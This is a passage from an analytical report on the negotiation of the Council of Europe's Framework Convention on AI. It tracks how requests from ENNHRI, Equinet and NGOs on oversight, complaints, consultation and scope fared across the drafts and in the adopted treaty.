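| Stakeholder consultation by authorities | General duty on public discussion only | None specific |
| Committee of Parties | Consultation of the Parties | CAHAI's paper; other Council of Europe treaties |
| Supervisory authorities on the committee | None | Convention 108+ |
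| Standing stakeholder subgroup | None | None specific |
| Power to monitor compliance | None | None specific |

The networks had good precedents for making the authorities strong, but they cited none for the two requests that would have guaranteed NHRIs and equality bodies a role of their own: the duty to inform and consult them, and the seats in the subgroup.

### How good was the argument for involving NHRIs?

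ENNHRI and Equinet argued mainly from the experience of NHRIs and equality bodies. They wrote that these bodies already did legal work on complaints, raised awareness, advised businesses that develop AI and helped governments map how public authorities use it. States had created these bodies to provide independent human rights oversight, and the treaty's supervisory authorities would work in the same field.

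The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. It makes sense to connect the supervision of a human rights treaty to the public bodies that already have a legal mandate for human rights. The claim about experience had no examples or figures to support it, and less than a year earlier ENNHRI had been running a basic course on AI for its members. Some institutions clearly had expertise, but the statement doesn't show how many.

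At the members' meeting in Amsterdam at the end of March 2023, heads and senior staff of NHRIs and equality bodies met the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, Dunja Mijatović. According to Equinet, she recognised their critical role in preventing harm from AI. Participants complained that they lacked information about automated decision-making, including in public institutions. This supports the request for a duty to inform, which would address that problem, but it also suggests that NHRIs and equality bodies could not yet oversee such systems well with the powers they had.

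The two networks also had an interest in the outcome, because their members stood to gain information, influence over new regulators, seats in a European advisory group and, if governments designated them, an important new function. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who stood to gain less.

In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, a group of NGOs including AlgorithmWatch, CINGO and the consumer organisation BEUC also asked CAI to "institutionalize cooperation with national human rights structures". These groups would not have received the new mandates. Most of the networks' other requests would have been useful even if NHRIs had gained nothing from them. For example, a complaints procedure helps the person complaining whichever authority runs it.

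ENNHRI and Equinet did not discuss a difficulty that could arise if an NHRI became a supervisory authority. Under the networks' minimum list, the NHRI would have to decide cases and sometimes impose penalties, in addition to its usual advisory work. Companies may become less open with a body that advises them on human rights one year and penalises them the next. States could solve this by separating the two functions or by choosing another authority. If they chose another authority, the duty to consult would matter even more to NHRIs.

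### What the NGOs asked for

The NGOs' January statement listed eleven items, including oversight, and covered far more of the treaty than the joint statement did. Its signatories wanted the treaty to apply to public and private bodies without blanket exemptions, and to include AI used for national security and "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. They called for a ban on systems that posed unacceptable risks to human rights, such as inherently discriminatory uses of biometrics or mass surveillance in policing and migration. They also wanted public bodies to be required to assess the impact of their AI systems and make the assessments public.

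Their concern about scope reflected a disagreement among the negotiators. The zero draft covered public and private actors and excluded only uses related to national defence. Statewatch noticed that the United Kingdom, unlike several other delegations, did not say in its comments that the treaty should cover the private sector, which seemed to match the American position. Japan had asked how anyone could separate defence applications from others at the design stage, since the same AI system can often serve both.

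By summer the NGOs had narrowed their focus to four priorities. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that they set these out in a letter sent to CAI's Chair and secretariat on 4 July. A broad definition of AI and the rejection of blanket exemptions for defence and security came first, followed by public impact assessments and clear criteria for prohibitions. Redress, independent oversight and enforcement shared the last item. Müller's *Battle in Strasbourg* presents what appears to be the same letter as a counterweight to narrow state interests and company lobbying.

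ENNHRI and Equinet, by contrast, devoted their whole joint statement to the question the NGOs put last, and did not mention defence, security or prohibited systems. The two sets of requests depended on each other, because an authority with every power on the networks' list could not use the treaty to investigate a system the treaty exempted, and broad coverage would help few people if nobody could act on their complaints.

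The joint statement addressed one chapter, so its focus is not evidence that the networks cared little about scope. The April plenary took up scope, including the private sector, defence and national security, under a separate agenda item. Equinet wrote in March 2024 that it had repeatedly stressed "comprehensive scope" as well as independent oversight, starting in CAHAI. The joint statement shows that ENNHRI and Equinet had the most detailed proposals to offer on the design of institutions like their own.

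## How much of what ENNHRI asked for is in the treaty?

The Framework Convention includes more than half of ENNHRI's main requests in a weaker form, but none in full. Governments that join must have independent oversight, give people a way to complain, and promote cooperation between the overseers and existing human rights bodies "where practicable". They do not have to inform or consult their NHRI about any particular AI system, and the treaty is more lenient on companies and national security than ENNHRI wanted.

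The table tracks twelve requests through four texts: the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January; the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July; the draft published on 18 December (Council of Europe, 2023); and the final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The first nine requests come from ENNHRI's 2022 comments and its statement with Equinet. The last three come from the statement it delivered on 14 March 2024, the final day of the negotiations. Ævarsdóttir's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes that statement at length. Ævarsdóttir is an Icelandic politician who followed the negotiations for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments.

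| Request | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Adopted treaty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent oversight with detailed safeguards | Independent authorities, mainly for risk assessment | Independent "mechanisms" for the whole treaty | Same | Same | Partly met |
| Powers to investigate, decide and sanction | None listed | "Necessary powers" | Same | Same | Partly met |
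| Individual complaints to the authority | "Effective redress mechanisms" | Remedies, but no complaints clause | Complaint to the oversight mechanism, not yet agreed | Complaint to "competent authorities" | Partly met |
| Access to information, including source code | Only for people affected | Also for authorised bodies | Same | Same, without source code | Partly met |
| Duty to inform and consult NHRIs and equality bodies | None | Cooperation "where practicable" | Same | Same | Partly met |
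| Firm duty of public consultation | "Strive to ensure" | Same | Same, with "as appropriate" | "Seek to ensure", "as appropriate" | Not met |
| Committee of Parties | Consultation of the Parties | Conference of the Parties | Same | Same | Not met |
| Stakeholder involvement through a standing subgroup | None | None | Cooperation and public hearings | Same | Partly met |
| Power to monitor governments' compliance | None | None | None | Governments report on themselves | Partly met |
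| Equal coverage of companies | Covered | Covered | Three options | Each government chooses its approach | Not met |
| Coverage of national security | Covered, except defence | Covered, with restrictions allowed | Four options | Exempt | Not met |
| Clear criteria for bans | Possibility of bans | Mechanisms for bans | Same | Duty to "assess the need" | Not met |

### Oversight within each country

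The revised zero draft gave "national supervisory authorities" the task of overseeing risk and impact assessments. By July 2023, the negotiators' text instead gave "effective mechanisms" the broader task of overseeing compliance with the whole treaty. The new term was vaguer, because a mechanism could be a unit inside a larger body, while an authority is normally an identifiable office.

Article 26 of the treaty requires oversight mechanisms to work "independently and impartially" and to have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is close to what ENNHRI and Equinet had requested, which included "all powers necessary for the effective fulfillment of their tasks". But they had also wanted a minimum list of powers, which the treaty does not include. A government could argue that its mechanism needs only to collect information and publish reports.

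ENNHRI and Equinet had hoped that the explanatory memorandum, published as the explanatory report, would set out detailed safeguards for independence. In it, the Council of Europe (2024) calls for functional independence from the relevant parts of the executive and legislature, and for human rights expertise. However, it also accepts "oversight functions embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI. The networks had asked for formal as well as functional independence. An embedded unit may have its own staff and procedures, but it is still part of a government that uses AI itself.

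### Cooperation with existing human rights bodies

ENNHRI's request for cooperation would have given NHRIs a role even where a government chose another body to oversee the treaty. The January 2023 draft had no provision for such cooperation. A few months later, ENNHRI and Equinet proposed a duty to inform and consult. By July the draft had a clause on cooperation, the substance of which did not change afterwards.

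The clause, now the last paragraph of Article 26, applies to a government whose oversight mechanisms are "different from existing human rights structures". That government must "take measures, where practicable, to promote effective cooperation" between the two.

If a regulator discovered that the fraud detection system in the earlier example singled out people of one ethnic origin, the networks' proposal would have required it to inform and consult the country's NHRI or equality body. Article 26 places a much more general duty on the state, which might meet it by arranging regular meetings between the two bodies or having them sign an agreement on sharing information. If the regulator then did not tell the NHRI about the system, the NHRI could complain that cooperation was poor, but not that the regulator had breached a specific duty to inform it.

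The words "where practicable" weaken the duty further, though less than "where appropriate" would have. "Practicable" is about whether something can be done, while "where appropriate", which other articles use, leaves a government more room to decide that a step is undesirable. A government relying on "where practicable" should at least be able to name an obstacle, such as a secrecy law or a lack of staff. But the treaty gives no international body the power to rule on whether the obstacle is real. The Conference of the Parties, in which the treaty's members meet, can only make recommendations.

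The clause's opening condition may matter more than the qualifier. The explanatory report counts data protection authorities, equality bodies and NHRIs as "specialised human rights mechanisms". A government that gave the job to its data protection authority could therefore argue that it had used an existing human rights structure, and that this paragraph did not require it to promote cooperation with its NHRI.

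The explanatory report also contains a good answer to that argument. It names NHRIs as bodies that may share oversight, and it describes Article 26 as requiring governments to promote "effective communication and co-operation" among these bodies, without including the words "where practicable". But the Council of Europe states at the start of the report that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The report could help an NHRI persuade a government, but "where practicable" remains in the treaty.

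NHRIs also lost a provision that ENNHRI and Equinet had welcomed, under which the new authorities' powers would not affect those of existing human rights bodies. The oversight article has had no such provision since at least July 2023. Article 21 of the treaty protects existing rights and legal obligations, but it does not expressly protect the powers of institutions.

### Complaints and information

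The revised zero draft provided for "effective redress mechanisms" but did not specify a complaints procedure. In December 2023 the draft included a right to complain to the oversight mechanism itself, in square brackets because governments had not agreed on it. Article 14 of the treaty requires "an effective possibility for persons concerned to lodge a complaint to competent authorities". According to the explanatory report, those authorities may include the oversight mechanism, so a government may send complainants elsewhere.

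ENNHRI said in March 2024 that it was pleased to see "some possibility to lodge a complaint". Under the treaty, someone wrongly denied a benefit by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority, but the treaty does not guarantee that the authority can obtain the evidence and order a remedy. The wider duty to provide remedies applies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a state's existing international obligations. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is not meant to create new human rights.

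Governments must also ensure that relevant information is documented and given to "bodies authorised to access that information", but only for systems that could "significantly affect human rights". This partly meets the networks' request for access, though the commentary on oversight does not mention source code. Each government decides which bodies to authorise and, according to the explanatory report, which systems could significantly affect human rights.

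### Public consultation

ENNHRI wanted the treaty to require governments to hold public discussions about AI and to consult people whenever they considered using it. Article 19 instead requires each government to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI are, "as appropriate", duly considered through public discussion and consultation. The explanatory report leaves the topics, frequency and form to governments, and suggests methods such as surveys, citizen juries and public hearings. It lists NHRIs among those governments should involve, along with the general public, industry experts, academics and civil society.

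In December 2023 the negotiators were still considering a sentence that would have required governments to take the results of consultations into account when making AI policy. The treaty uses only the weaker phrase "duly considered", and applies it to the questions under discussion, not to the results of consultations. The explanatory report says governments "could" tell participants what happened to their contributions.

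ENNHRI had more success with its request for a general duty on equal access to public debate. The January 2023 draft contained such a duty, and Article 5 of the treaty keeps it, but now only requires governments to adopt measures that "seek to protect" democratic processes, including fair access to public debate.

### The Conference of the Parties and reporting

ENNHRI and Equinet wanted a committee to replace the zero draft's "Consultation of the Parties", but the negotiators chose a "Conference of the Parties" instead. Under Article 23, the Conference can consider problems in applying the treaty, make recommendations on how to interpret it, propose amendments and help settle disputes. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty entering into force. The treaty sets no fixed schedule for the Conference's meetings.

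The Conference consists of "representatives of the Parties", so a government could send someone from its oversight body but does not have to. This differs little from the networks' own proposal, which would also have left that choice to governments. The larger difference is that the treaty does not create the standing subgroup of advisers they proposed. Instead, the Conference is to facilitate cooperation with "relevant stakeholders", including through public hearings "where appropriate", so NHRIs could contribute but have no permanent role.

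The networks had also wanted the European body to monitor and report on compliance. Article 24 instead requires each government to report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from companies. The Conference decides the format of the reports but has no explicit power to investigate whether they are accurate or complete.

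Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit monitoring power, but argued that the Conference could review compliance using its powers to identify problems and make recommendations. That reading is reasonable, but the strength of the reviews will depend largely on the rules of procedure. Those rules require consensus, so one government could keep the reviews weak.

### Companies, national security and bans

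ENNHRI's statement of 14 March 2024 covered much more than oversight. Its first criticism was that the treaty did not cover the public and private sectors equally. Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts", but they can choose to do so either by applying the treaty's main obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report. ENNHRI called the result "an important protection gap".

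ENNHRI's second criticism was of the national security exemption. Governments do not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. ENNHRI argued that existing human rights treaties deal with security differently. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, security can justify restricting certain rights, but the restriction remains subject to the Convention. Ævarsdóttir made the same argument and added that governments do not have to report on their use of the exemption.

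The wording on bans also became weaker. The July and December drafts required governments to create mechanisms for banning or suspending uses of AI considered incompatible with human rights, or for taking other appropriate measures. The treaty only requires each government to "assess the need" for such steps, and lets it decide for itself which uses are incompatible. ENNHRI had wanted "clear and unambiguous criteria".

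The Drafting Group settled the compromise on companies at a very late stage. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenaries but, like ENNHRI, could not enter the Drafting Group, wrote that the plenary had no time for "meaningful analysis and debate". ENNHRI complained more mildly about procedure, mentioning "obstacles" but praising the "commendable goodwill" with which others had tried to remove them.

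### Why a match does not prove influence

The cooperation clause is the provision that ENNHRI most likely helped to obtain. It was missing in January 2023, ENNHRI and Equinet asked for something similar that spring, and it appeared in the July draft. That draft marks the whole oversight article as a proposal by the Chair and the secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed. The Chair and the secretariat would have known of the joint statement because it was addressed to the plenary.

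But NGOs had made much the same request in January, in the statement published by Access Now. Governments may have wanted the clause too, since many already had several bodies working on human rights and would need to coordinate them. The Drafting Group had worked on the chapter in private by then, and the official reports rarely attribute proposals to anyone. The timing makes it plausible that ENNHRI influenced the clause, but it doesn't show whether the clause would have appeared anyway.

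Other partial successes also have rival explanations. The Council of Europe's committee on democracy and governance had joined ENNHRI in asking for wider access to public debate. CAHAI had proposed a right to a remedy before a national authority in 2021, well before the joint statement. According to Ævarsdóttir, the duty to report was part of a compromise between governments on the treaty's scope, and partly made up for the freedom they gained in deciding how to deal with companies.

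### How others judged the final draft

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which had representatives in the EU's delegation to the negotiations, published its concerns on 11 March 2024, the first day of the last plenary. It warned that the draft's "very high level of generality" and "largely declarative nature" would lead countries to apply it differently. It also opposed limiting the treaty to public authorities and regretted the lack of "red lines" prohibiting unacceptable uses of AI. The EDPS was commenting on a draft that predated the final compromise governments approved that week.

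Amnesty International welcomed the plan for a first binding human rights instrument on AI but wanted a much stricter text. In a submission to Ævarsdóttir on 11 April, it called for bans on practices such as public facial recognition and predictive policing. It also opposed blanket exemptions for security, defence and research. Like ENNHRI, it wanted the treaty to cover companies fully and human rights experts to be involved.

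The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee was more favourable. In the draft opinion it proposed to the Assembly in April, it welcomed the treaty and found that it contained most of the Assembly's ethical principles. But it regretted the unequal treatment of companies, which it called "a significant loophole", and proposed eleven amendments. One would have given national oversight mechanisms the power to investigate and to act on complaints, both of which were on ENNHRI and Equinet's list. Ævarsdóttir, who prepared the opinion, agreed with ENNHRI that phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where practicable" could make the treaty harder to enforce.

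The treaty that ministers adopted on 17 May contains none of the eleven amendments. ENNHRI had also appealed to the ministers to address its concerns. The treaty's provisions on companies, national security and bans are the same in substance as those in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the ministers had sent to the Assembly.

### The case for flexibility

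Defenders of the treaty argue that it had to suit countries with very different legal systems, including countries outside Europe that the Council of Europe wanted as parties. Ævarsdóttir accepted this argument despite her criticisms. She said the treaty's potential global reach was part of its value, and she expected later instruments and the Conference of the Parties to make its general provisions more precise.

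The explanatory report adds the more practical reason that people use AI in settings as different as courts, recruitment and advertising, and that most countries already have laws and institutions covering some of these uses. Many articles therefore let governments "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country with a good system can keep it. ENNHRI also complained about the treaty's frequent references to domestic law. The report says these should matter only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does.

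This is a good argument for letting each country decide which body should oversee AI, but a less convincing one for including "where practicable" in the cooperation clause. Without those words, governments could still have chosen how to promote cooperation, including inexpensive ways, so the qualifier mainly helps a government that wants to do nothing.

Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who advises ALLAI, was disappointed with the negotiations and the result, but he expected that the Conference of the Parties could improve matters. He pointed out that similar committees had helped turn the Council of Europe's treaties on data protection and cybercrime into global benchmarks. The comparison is encouraging, but the AI treaty's Conference has rather general powers and will need governments willing to use them.

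### The treaty after its adoption

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Signing alone does not make it binding. The January 2023 draft required six ratifications, including four by member states. The number of signatures and ratifications in late 2026 is unconfirmed, so it is also unconfirmed whether the treaty is in force.

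The European Commission signed the treaty for the EU on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but the EU must also formally conclude it to become a party. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June, are part of a proposal to conclude it. Even if the EU becomes a party, EU countries will apply EU rules on AI in their dealings with one another, as Article 27 of the treaty provides. For ENNHRI's members in those countries, their powers and duties under EU law may therefore matter more in practice than the treaty's general wording.

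ENNHRI continued to work with the Council of Europe on AI, and in 2025 commented on the Council's handbook on human rights and AI. It is unconfirmed whether the network has a seat in CDNET, the steering committee that replaced CAI. ENNHRI was an observer in CAI under that committee's terms of reference, so CDNET's terms would have needed to include it as well.
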